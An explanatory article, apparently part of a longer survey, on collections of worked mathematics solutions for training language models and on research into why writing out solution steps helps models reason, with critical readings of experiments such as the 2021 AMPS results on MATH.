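NVIDIA's dataset led by 4.8 points on MATH in the shorter runs and by 9.6 in the longer ones. Part of the advantage may come from its size, because the models trained on OpenWebMath and FineMath went through the same pages several times. But size can't explain all of it, since MegaMath-Web is twice as large and produced the lowest MATH scores. Better extraction and filtering could plausibly explain the rest, because the datasets draw on heavily overlapping sets of pages.

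The GSM8K results are much less clear. The lead over FineMath is 0.3 points in one set of runs and 0.6 in the other. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried four models for cleaning the same 7 million pages, and GSM8K scores ranged from 73.92% to 79.98% depending on the model, a wider range than separates the four datasets in the shorter runs. Pages cleaned by Phi-4 gave better results on both benchmarks than pages cleaned by much larger models, which suggests that some of the variation is noise. No run left mathematics out or isolated the worked solutions, so the ablation compares mixed collections with each other.

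### Tutoring services

Tutoring services have solutions that teachers wrote for students. QANDA, an app from the South Korean company Mathpresso, lets students submit problems and get answers from teachers. It also has a rule-based solver that handles equations step by step. In *Data Driven Approach for Mathematical Problem Solving*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) turned both kinds of solution into training data.

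One solver example is the equation (x+3)/(x+2) − x/(x−2) = 5x/(x²−4). The solver multiplies both sides by x²−4 and adds the condition that x²−4 is not zero. It simplifies the result to 5x = −x − 6, finds x = −1 and checks that (−1)² − 4 is not zero, a step it always includes but a student might well skip.

The question-answering data covers harder problems and is less reliable. In one example, the task is to find f(1) + f(−1), where f is a function on −1, 0 and 1 and x·f(x) is constant. The solution is right that the constant must be 0, because x·f(x) is 0 at x = 0, but wrong that f(x) = 0 for all x, since f(0) could be anything. The final answer, 0, is still correct, so a check of final answers would not catch the mistake.

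Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the QANDA data: Llama 2, a general model, and Llemma, which had already been further pretrained on mathematics. They then fine-tuned both on MetaMath, a set of problems in a uniform format, so that a program could extract their answers. Compared with fine-tuning on MetaMath alone, adding the QANDA data raised accuracy on MATH from 19.8% to 31.4% for Llama 2 and from 30.0% to 36.1% for Llemma. On GSM8K, Llama 2 went from 66.5% to 66.2% and Llemma from 69.2% to 71.0%. Most of the data is algebra, and Llemma also improved most in algebra, by 10 points compared with 2 in number theory. The models given QANDA data also had more training overall, which may explain part of the gain.

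### Contest problems and copyright

Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics, runs a forum where members post their own solutions to olympiad-level problems. It also runs Alcumus, a practice system with solutions written by the company's staff. On 2 January 2025 the company sent a copyright notice to Hugging Face, which hosted the MATH benchmark. According to Art of Problem Solving (2025), over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH closely match problems in Alcumus, and the rest may also come from Alcumus.

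The company accepts that it did not write all the problems. Some come from competitions such as MATHCOUNTS, which gave it permission to use them. But it claims every solution as its own. One of its examples asks for the smallest dot product of two vectors of lengths 3 and 4. The product is 12 cos θ, which is smallest when cos θ = −1, so the answer is −12. A staff member wrote this problem and its solution for Alcumus in 2019, and MATH contains nearly identical versions of both. If the company is right, the solutions in MATH are teaching material from an online school.

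Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* describes the benchmark but no longer gives access to it. A platform can take material down after such a notice without a court ruling, so the removal does not settle who owns the solutions. The removal also had little practical effect. According to Inspect Evals' *MATH*, a page in the UK government's library of AI tests, the original was unavailable by 16 January 2025, and the library's developers switched to another copy. The complaint covers Alcumus but not the forum.

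Textbook authors filed a proposed class action against Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission or payment (Law360, *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*). In July 2026, the publishers Hachette, Elsevier and Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over its Gemini models (Katz, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*, 2026). Textbook authors sued OpenAI in August, arguing that schools may stop buying textbooks if models can absorb each new edition (Albanese, *U.S. Textbook Authors Sue OpenAI for Copyright Infringement*, 2026).

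Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which has led to further disputes. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that a textbook authors' association asked the court to recognise how much harder the claims process is for authors than for publishers. These cases concern textbooks in general, but they affect anyone who collects worked solutions from commercial textbooks. The books in MathPile were free to read, but free access does not by itself give permission to reuse them.

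### Steps that textbooks leave out

Even a textbook with perfect formulas and clear rights skips steps that its author expects readers to fill in. For example, a proof that √2 is irrational may go from "n² is even" to "n is even" without showing that the square of an odd number 2k + 1 is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd.

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) turned such gaps into questions. They used language models to convert 2,118 university textbooks to text and extract theorems, lemmas and definitions with their proofs. The models then looked for missing reasoning in each proof, rewrote each gap as a self-contained question, and answered it. This produced 918,235 candidate questions, of which 174,431 passed the quality checks. The resulting collection, TOME-Math, contains these questions and 205,861 proofs. A language model decided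 what counts as a gap, and a mathematician might well count fewer.

Fang and colleagues used TOME-Math for supervised fine-tuning, not pretraining, of a 30-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. To measure the value of the gap questions, they repeated the fine-tuning without them. They counted each answer to the long textbook exercises as correct only if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found no serious error in any of eight separate reviews.

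| Test | With gap questions | Without | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long textbook exercises | 43.86% | 38.72% | 5.14 |
| Questions with a checkable answer | 43.96% | 38.91% | 5.05 |
| MiniF2F, competition problems | 57.43% | 50.73% | 6.70 |
| ProofNet, undergraduate proofs | 42.98% | 36.21% | 6.77 |
| MATH-500 | 76.55% | 73.84% | 2.71 |
| AIME 2026 | 10.19% | 9.12% | 1.07 |

The model trained without gap questions lost the most on the tests of proofs and less on MATH-500 and AIME, where only the final answer counts. Gap questions make up 46% of TOME-Math, so this model probably also had far fewer examples, which may account for some of the loss. Keeping the examples in chapter order also helped, but a collection that splits books into separate problems loses that order. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the examples, the model lost 4.0 points on the long exercises and 1.3 on MATH-500.

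### Filtering by teaching quality

Filters such as FineMath's give a page a single score, although a page can be accurate and badly explained, or lively and wrong. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, score these qualities separately. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of excerpts from educational web pages and chose the better one by each criterion. The criterion for teaching structure favours small steps and worked examples. A smaller model then learned to give each text a score s of its own, such that

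probability that text j beats text i = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j − s_i))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. On held-out pairs, the smaller model matched GPT-4.1-mini's choices 92% of the time on average, and it needs little enough compute to run on a whole collection. Garrod and colleagues scored 322 million web pages and kept the 16% that were above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure.

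They then pretrained models with about a billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each. Web text made up 70% of the training mixture, and in that portion filtered pages replaced ordinary educational pages. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 38.1% to 39.0%. A version that the team had accidentally filtered with a stricter threshold for teaching structure reached 39.6%. These are single runs, and the gains came mainly from two of the benchmarks, one on school science and one on common sense.

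Every mixture contained the same 10% of mathematical text from FineMath, which Garrod and colleagues did not filter by teaching quality. None of the nine benchmarks was a dedicated mathematics test. Scores hardly changed on the two closest, which were broad knowledge tests that include some mathematics questions. Whether choosing well-taught solutions would make a model better at mathematics is still an open question.

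## Why solution steps might teach multi-step reasoning

A worked solution only spells out what the question already implies. In the Khan Academy problem about a history class, the 60 students and the girl-to-boy ratio of 9 to 6 determine that there are 24 boys, and the solution finds this by dividing the class into 4 sets of 15. It is therefore not obvious why a model should gain anything from seeing such steps in its training data, or from writing them before it answers. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which suggest collecting different kinds of solutions. Most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, where researchers can control the training data exactly.

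### Several easy predictions instead of one hard one

A model that learns only from an answer key has to add 9 and 6, divide 60 by the result and multiply by 6 before it produces its first number. The Khan solution spreads this work over three numbers. The table shows the penalty on each number, using invented probabilities for a model that is fairly good at small calculations.

| Text | Number to predict | Calculation needed | Probability | Penalty (natural log) |
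|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 15 | 9 + 6 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Worked solution | 4 | 60 ÷ 15 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Worked solution | 24 | 4 × 6 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Answer key | 24 | 6 × 60 ÷ (9 + 6) | 0.20 | 1.61 |

With the answer key, the penalty on the 24 is the same whichever of the three operations the model gets wrong. A model that can't divide is penalized mainly at the 4 in the worked solution, so training adjusts the parameters that matter for division. The worked solution also supplies the correct earlier steps, so a model that would have added 9 and 6 wrongly still practices dividing 60 by 15.

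When the model faces a new question, it has to write the steps itself, and there are usually several ways to do so. If s stands for one complete set of steps, the probability that the model ends up with a given answer is

p(answer | question) = sum over s of p(s | question) × p(answer | question, s)

Suppose the model starts with sets of 15 in 60% of attempts. In another 20% it works out that boys make up 6/15 of the class, and in the remaining 20% it mistakenly takes 6/9 of 60, which gives 40. If it finishes each sound method correctly 90% of the time, its probability of reaching 24 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. A tester can estimate such probabilities by having the model write many solutions and counting how often each answer comes up.

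The equation is a rule of probability and holds whether or not steps are useful. Steps help only if the model has learned the two factors on the right better than it has learned to answer immediately, as in the invented example, where the probability is 0.72 with steps and 0.20 without them.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, tested which steps make the difference. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122, and varied only the solutions:

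| Solutions in the training data | Accuracy on new equations |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 56.4% |
| List of operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" | 58.7% |
| Each operation followed by the resulting equation | 97.3% |

The extra length of the solutions with all the equations doesn't explain the result. Accuracy was nearly the same when the team gave every version an equal number of training tokens, which left the version with equations only 24,536 examples.

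An operations-only solution to the ratio problem would list the steps (add the two sides of the ratio, divide the class size by the sum, and multiply by the boys' side) without giving the intermediate results, 15 and 4. The model would have to work out both numbers internally. Khan Academy's hints include such results, but a textbook solution that reads "simplify and solve for x" leaves them out.

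The team found much the same with stories in which people move objects around and the model must say where someone will look for an object. A model that restated each event and then listed everyone's current beliefs answered 86.6% of questions correctly. A model that restated each event and described only what had changed got 43.8%, though its text was about three-quarters as long (a median of 648 tokens against 852). A model that picked out only the key sentences got 69.4% with a median of 38 tokens.

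Larger models also seem to work from the question and their last few lines. Nadgir and colleagues let the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model use only the question and its most recent tokens. It kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K with the last 70 tokens of its own reasoning, and on MATH-500 with the last 400. Its correct solutions were typically about ten times as long as these windows. With 70 random earlier tokens instead, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to zero.

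These experiments fine-tuned or tested models that had already finished pretraining, so they don't show what solutions add to a web-scale pretraining mixture. They also don't show that solutions need to resemble teaching material. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) concludes from a related analysis that steps can be useful even if people can't understand them. If steps helped only by making predictions easier, bare lines of numbers might work as well as Khan Academy's full sentences.

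### More computation before the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A transformer runs the text through the same layers for each token it produces, so it has no more computation available for the answer to a long calculation than for the word "the". Writing out the steps gives the model more computation before it answers, because each new token brings another pass through the layers, and that pass can use the results of earlier ones. In the ratio problem, a model can use one pass for the 15, another for the 4 and another for the 24.

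Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that writing out steps can make a large difference to what a transformer can compute. They studied evaluating expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic with remainders so that every number fit in one token. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. For any fixed number of layers, some expressions are too long for a transformer to evaluate without writing out steps, unless its width grows faster than any power of the expression's length. But a transformer with five layers and a constant width can write out a correct step-by-step solution for an expression of any length.

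The proof compares transformers with electronic circuits. Earlier work had shown that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Feng and colleagues showed that both of their tasks are at least as hard as everything in NC¹, a class whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. The result therefore depends on the two classes being different, which researchers widely believe but have not proved. Writing steps avoids the limit because each token feeds back into the network, so the whole computation gets deeper as the solution gets longer.

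How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for a question of length n:

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Perhaps slightly more, though they know of no problem where such steps help |
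| In proportion to n | Also every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Tracking a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps is a task of this kind, and a transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs one step per swap. Merrill and Sabharwal got their stronger results by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with one written token for each step of the machine. They made some idealising assumptions about attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens, and slightly altered the standard design. Later work has not overturned the basic contrast with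 transformers that write no steps, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, still places inside TC⁰.

These theorems imply little about school mathematics, as the ratio problem shows. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), TC⁰ includes multiplication and division of whole numbers, so a transformer with enough layers could calculate 6 × 60 ÷ 15 without writing out any steps. The theorems also concern problems that grow without limit, whereas a GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps. Extra computation may still help real models, which have limited size and imperfect training, but the proofs don't establish this.

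A model that can represent a solution will not necessarily learn it, so Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks. Three-layer models trained with steps were almost always right, while models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers. The models trained with steps could also handle problems somewhat longer than any in their training data, such as expressions with 16 to 18 operators after training on expressions with up to 15.

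In this comparison, the models trained on steps had both more computation before the final answer and more tokens to learn from. A solution to five equations in five unknowns gave them about 500 tokens, while the answer-only models learned only from the tokens of the final answer. Nadgir and colleagues' operations-only solutions come closer to isolating the effect of computation, because writing them gives the model many more passes through its layers but no intermediate results. These solutions added only about 2 points over immediate answers, so extra passes alone were evidently not enough for that model.

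Writing more tokens is only one way for a model to do more computation. A looped transformer runs its input through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results that, at least for deterministic computations, such models can do anything a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. An ordinary transformer can add passes only by writing more tokens, and it has to learn what to write.

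### Joining facts that seldom appear together

Another explanation starts from the training data. Most documents stay close to one topic, so a text collection may often connect A with B, and B with C, but hardly ever A with C. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's article on France names Paris, and its article on Paris describes the climate, but the article on France is unlikely to describe the weather in Paris. If A affects C only through B, then

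p(C | A) = sum over B of p(C | B) × p(B | A)

A model that has learned both links can combine them by writing "Paris" before it describes the climate. For the ratio problem, the training text may contain many examples of 9 + 6 = 15 and of 60 ÷ 15 = 4, but few or none with 9, 6, 60 and 24 together.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that steps help in a simple version of this situation. Their data is a chain of variables in which each depends on the one before. The model is trained only on neighbouring pairs, with a mild pull towards giving every outcome the same probability. For two variables that are not neighbours, there is no data to counteract this pull, so the model's direct estimate gives every outcome the same probability. Going through the variables in between gives a mixture of the true probabilities and equal ones, which is closer to the truth. For example, if there are two outcomes,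 the true probability of one is 0.9, and the mixture is 80% truth, then the direct estimate is 0.5 and the step-by-step estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 binary variables that influence one another through a network of links. Each training example listed the values of some of the variables. They chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never included both variables of a pair in the same example. They tested how well the models could predict one variable in a pair from the other, either directly or after writing values for other variables.

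The benefit of writing intermediate variables depended on which variables appeared together in training. When each example covered one small neighbourhood of the network, writing them clearly improved the predictions, even when the model chose the variables itself. Writing irrelevant variables didn't help. When each example covered almost the whole network, intermediate variables made little difference. When the examples contained groups of variables that had little influence on each other, the model hardly learned the links, so it had no reliable steps to chain. The model predicted pairs of variables that had appeared together in training almost perfectly without intermediate steps.

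Training on neighbourhoods was also efficient. With steps, the model's estimates were very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on almost all the variables at once, including the tested pairs, needed over three times as much training to match this without steps.

Nadgir and colleagues extended this idea from pairs of variables to whole solutions. If each token in a solution depends only on the few tokens before it, every solution is a path through a network of short links, and a model that has learned all the links can combine them into solutions it has never seen. The ratio template gives a rough idea of how much less such a model has to learn. With its usual ranges, the version that gives the class size and requires the number of boys has 324 sets of numbers, and a model that memorised answers would need all 324. The steps involve 185 calculations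 (81 additions, 68 divisions and 36 multiplications). If the ratio could use numbers from 2 to 100 and the class could have 2 to 50 groups, there would be 480,249 problems but only 24,305 calculations, about a twentieth as many.

They proved a general bound for this saving. If a solution counts as covered when each of its links appears somewhere in the training data, then the number of random examples needed to cover all but a share ε of the possible solutions is at most

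number of links ÷ ε

Covering 95% of the solutions therefore takes at most 20 examples per link. Small transformers trained on artificial paths needed about seven examples per link. In some cases, they learned over 95% of all paths after training on a hundred-billionth of them.

When the team disguised the links by swapping symbols in a way that depended on the position in the text, the transformers needed many more examples, although the underlying structure was unchanged. This may be a reason to use consistent notation in collections of worked solutions, though the team did not test that.

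Prystawski and colleagues chose strongly related variables for their tests, because a model can predict weakly related ones quite well without knowing how they are connected. They also say that their findings apply less well when the prompt contains solved examples, as it usually does when base models are tested on GSM8K and MATH. A school exercise also isn't much like the question about Paris, since it gives all the numbers it needs. The training data may instead lack the combination of operations, and a collection of single-step exercises might teach each operation without showing how to choose the next one.

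### Procedures that carry over to new numbers

If a model learned the ratio method as a procedure, an exercise about dividing 40 students in a ratio of 3 to 5 should also help it with the history class. If it mostly retrieved answers, the most useful documents would be those containing the 15, the 4 and the 24. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

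They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. The exact method would be to retrain the model without the document, which is far too expensive. The estimate instead uses

influence of document x on an answer = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer, and ∇f describes how f changes as the parameters change. L(x) is the loss on document x, and ∇L(x) describes how training on x would move the parameters. H measures how sharply the overall loss curves and adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. Making even this estimate for one question over the whole training set takes about as much compute as pretraining. The team therefore used a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, and 80 questions for each model.

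Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the other half needed calculation. The 7-billion-parameter model had to do two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and find the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had to find slopes and solve linear equations. Both models wrote out their steps, and the team measured how much pretraining documents influenced the whole solution.

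For calculation questions of the same type, the same documents tended to be influential even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Content found | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question, among the top 500 | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
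| Answer to a calculation question, among the top 500 | Two cases | None |
| Method for finding a slope, among the top 100 | 16 of 20 slope questions | All 20 slope questions |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found documents in the sample that contained a step's result, but these were not among the most influential. The slope documents gave the formula or implemented it in code, and one was a multiple-choice exercise. Individual documents also mattered less for calculation than for facts, which suggests that the models drew on many documents for a method.

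The result is encouraging for collections like AMPS because it suggests that varied demonstrations of a method matter more than covering every set of numbers. But the influential documents included bare formulas and code as well as exercises with solutions, and the team did not compare worked solutions with other ways of presenting a procedure. Stack Exchange posts were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data, and code was about twice as common. Both were also overrepresented among the documents that made the correct steps less likely.

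The models may have relied for calculation on very rare documents that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and the sample contained many answers. The overlap mostly disappeared on questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, though some of it came from the formatting of the steps. The estimates cover only part of each network and ignore the influence of fine-tuning data. All the tasks were simple, and the models already solved them at least 80% of the time, so the evidence on harder mathematics is weaker.

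A document can change the probability a model gives an answer without changing whether the model answers correctly. To test whether the two effects are linked, the team removed the most influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. They couldn't repeat this test for pretraining, where the link matters most for worked solutions.

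### Small pretraining experiments

Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence. In *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks*, Wang and Lu (2023) ran one that removed the steps. They generated an artificial data set, MsAT, in which each question gives the values of some symbols and an equation that connects them, then asks for the missing value. Each solution is a short program. In this style, the solution to the ratio problem would set the known numbers, add 9 and 6, divide 60 by the sum and multiply by 6, giving the result of each line a new name.

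The researchers trained models on MsAT before fine-tuning them on word problems. The models used RoBERTa, an older language model, to read the question and a second component to write the answer. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the standard version of one model, which replaced the numbers in the question with placeholders, scored 30.3%. With real numbers, split into single digits, its score fell to 27.6%, and training on MsAT raised it to 39.8%. On a version of SVAMP with much larger numbers, the scores were 30.3%, 19.6% and 36.2%, in the same order. A second type of model gained less, rising from 45.0% to 48.9% on SVAMP.

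When Wang and Lu replaced the programs in MsAT with bare answers, the model did poorly on both MsAT and SVAMP. This fits the idea that the steps themselves teach something useful. However, a Python interpreter ran the programs and did the arithmetic, whereas the answer-only model had to calculate for itself. The test therefore can't separate the effect of losing the steps from the effect of losing the interpreter. The word problems were also short, averaging 1.2 steps in SVAMP.

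In the same experiments, writing the calculations as programs worked better than writing them as plain mathematical expressions, which Wang and Lu attribute to the programs' clearer structure. They also got better results when they first trained only small added layers on MsAT and left the rest of RoBERTa unchanged. Training the whole network on these artificial exercises raised its MsAT score just as much but led to lower scores on all the word problems, probably because it damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary language.

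Related work uses procedures with no mathematical content. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on sequences generated by simple programs. Some sequences consisted of correctly nested brackets, and others the model had to copy without the repeated symbols. The models then learned tasks such as addition, sorting and finding an item in a long list. Each kind of sequence helped with some tasks and not with others. For instance, pretraining on removing repeats improved sorting to 93.5%, while a model without this pretraining scored 82.7% in the follow-up study. On addition with the digits in reverse order, the same pretraining lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 44.6%.

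That follow-up, *Procedural Pretraining* by Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), tested the idea on larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A short warm-up on procedural data reduced the amount of ordinary text the models needed afterwards. On the answer-only DeepMind Mathematics set, a warm-up of 10.4 million procedural tokens let a model reach the usual loss with 14% fewer tokens, a reduction of roughly 220 million from the usual 1.6 billion. The reductions were larger for web text (45%) and program code (33%). In the smaller models, shuffling the symbols within each procedural sequence removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on the sequences' structure.

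These sequences are not worked solutions. A sorting example, for instance, consists of an unsorted list followed by the sorted one, with no steps in between. The experiments therefore support the idea that practice with a procedure can transfer to other text, but they weaken the case that written steps are necessary for this. Jiang and colleagues tested the warmed-up models on language, code and common-sense tasks but not on GSM8K or MATH, so the effect on multi-step word problems is unknown.

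### When steps make answers worse

Writing steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If every step has to be right and the errors are independent, a chain of n steps with a success rate of r each succeeds with probability rⁿ. For five steps, a typical length for a GSM8K problem, that gives

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 and 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will therefore solve about 8% of five-step problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 77%. Writing out steps improves accuracy only if rⁿ, the chance of getting every step right, is higher than the model's accuracy when it answers at once. A model that guesses the answer to a five-step problem correctly 20% of the time would need to get each step right about 72% of the time to break even. Steps can therefore lower a weak model's accuracy and raise a stronger one's, even if both have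 trained on the same solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a similar snowballing of errors explained why GPT-2 did worse on MATH when it wrote out its solutions.

Multi-step reasoning is difficult partly because models train on finished solutions, where each line follows a correct one. When a model writes its own solution, the next line may follow a mistake it has made. If it writes that a set contains 16 students instead of 15, correct division and multiplication will then give it 3.75 sets and 22.5 boys.

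Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the next operation in their equation solvers' solutions with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. Such an operation doesn't change the value of x, but a model that follows its own steps has to undo it. The model that wrote out every equation was the most accurate without these replacements, but they disrupted it much more than the model that wrote only operations. When each operation had a 0.3 probability of being replaced, the model that wrote every equation solved 190 problems and the one that wrote only operations solved 428. At a probability of 0.2, the figures were 333 and 473.

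The model that wrote every equation also gave steps that matched its answers more often. At most 3% of its correct answers came with incorrect steps under any condition, compared with 16.6% for the operations-only model without interference and as much as 35% with it. The operations-only model handled bad steps better, largely because its answers depended less on them. When the team inserted an equation from a different problem, the model that wrote every equation tended to solve the new equation and ignore the original one. Models that wrote equations less often were more likely to correct an earlier mistake, and the team recommends a moderate number of intermediate results as a compromise.

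Mistakes in the training data seem to do less harm than mistakes during use, at least in simple tasks. Feng and colleagues removed a step and corrupted one token in 30% of their arithmetic training solutions, and a three-layer transformer trained on this data still scored over 95%. However, the examples all followed one format and 70% had no errors, so a forum thread with several skipped steps and an incorrect one is harder to learn from.

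## Experiments with the Khan Academy collection

Several teams have trained models on AMPS rather than on artificial equations and networks of variables. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that training on AMPS helped a small model about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a much stronger model on AMPS, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47% to almost zero.

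### The 2021 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues started with four versions of GPT-2, with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, that had already been pretrained on ordinary text. They continued pretraining each model with one pass through AMPS, giving extra weight to the Khan Academy problems. They then fine-tuned the models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Half of the fine-tuning examples paired a problem with its final answer, and the other half paired a problem with its full solution, so the same model could later produce either.

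In the main test, the models had to answer without writing any steps. The scores therefore measure how well a model trained on worked solutions answers directly, not its chain of thought. The team generated answers with beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial answers at each step and returning the best complete one.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on MATH alone, because OpenAI's interface did not allow pretraining on a collection as large as AMPS. They also tested two sizes of GPT-3 with few-shot prompting, using eight example problems with answers but no steps.

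| Model | Parameters (billions) | AMPS | Fine-tuned on MATH | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | 6.9% |
| BART | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | 4.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 | No | No | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 | No | Yes | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | No | No | 5.2% |

BART has a different design, in which one component reads the whole question and another writes the answer. The team also tried T5, a similar Google model, but its tokenizer drops many LaTeX symbols, and two weeks of adjusting its settings did not make it competitive. The best model in the table solved only about 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest.

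### Is AMPS worth a 130-fold increase in size?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the smallest GPT-2, which scored 5.4% after training on AMPS, with a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had not trained on AMPS. They give GPT-3's score as 5.2% in their text but 5.6% in their table. The table is probably right, because GPT-3's scores in the seven subjects also average 5.6%. The 5.2% may have come from the 175-billion-parameter model, which has that score in the table. At 5.6%, GPT-3 solved about 280 of the 5,000 test problems, while the small model solved about 270.

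A more serious problem is that the team did not report a score for any GPT-2 model fine-tuned on MATH without AMPS. If the smallest GPT-2 would have scored 5.0% without AMPS, the collection added almost nothing, but if it would have scored 2.5%, the collection more than doubled its accuracy. GPT-3's results can't replace the missing run, because GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in more than size. For example, the team split numbers into individual digits for its GPT-2 models.

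Chance also matters when scores are this low. If a model has a true accuracy of p, its score on n test problems varies with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.054 and n = 5,000, the standard error of a score is 0.32 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.46 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the test can't show which of the two models is better.

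The figure of 130 is large mainly because model size made little difference to the scores. Among the GPT-2 models, 15 times as many parameters added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase, so a 130-fold increase would add only 2.7 points. If GPT-3 models improved at the same rate, the uncertainty in the two scores (two standard errors either way) would allow any multiple from about 17 to 470. The claim is therefore in effect a guess that the smallest GPT-2 would have scored around 2.7% without AMPS. The team could have tested this with one more training run, and each of its runs took less than a day.

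The scores by subject fit the idea that AMPS teaches formulas and routine calculation, but the pattern could easily be chance. The small GPT-2 scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-3 in intermediate algebra (6.5% against 4.7%) and precalculus (7.3% against 5.8%), but lower in prealgebra (5.2% against 6.8%), geometry (5.7% against 7.1%) and counting and probability (2.8% against 4.1%). The subjects average about 700 test problems each, so these gaps have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

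### Solutions in the 2021 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues ran three more comparisons, each between two versions of the same GPT-2 model. The table includes these and the comparison with GPT-3.

| Comparison | Scores on MATH | Gap in problems | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B GPT-2 with AMPS; 13B GPT-3 without it | 5.4%; 5.6% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.3B GPT-2 with AMPS; with AMPS and Math Stack Exchange | 6.2%; 6.0% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
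| 1.5B GPT-2 fine-tuned with solutions; with answers only | 6.9%; 6.3% | 30 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 1.5B GPT-2 answering at once; writing a solution first | 6.9%; 5.3% | 80 | 1.6 | 0.48 |

For the second comparison, the team added about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from Math Stack Exchange to AMPS. Because the score did not improve, they concluded that AMPS is more useful for pretraining than varied real-world mathematical text. The result doesn't support this, because they did not train a model on the forum text alone and the scores differ by only ten problems.

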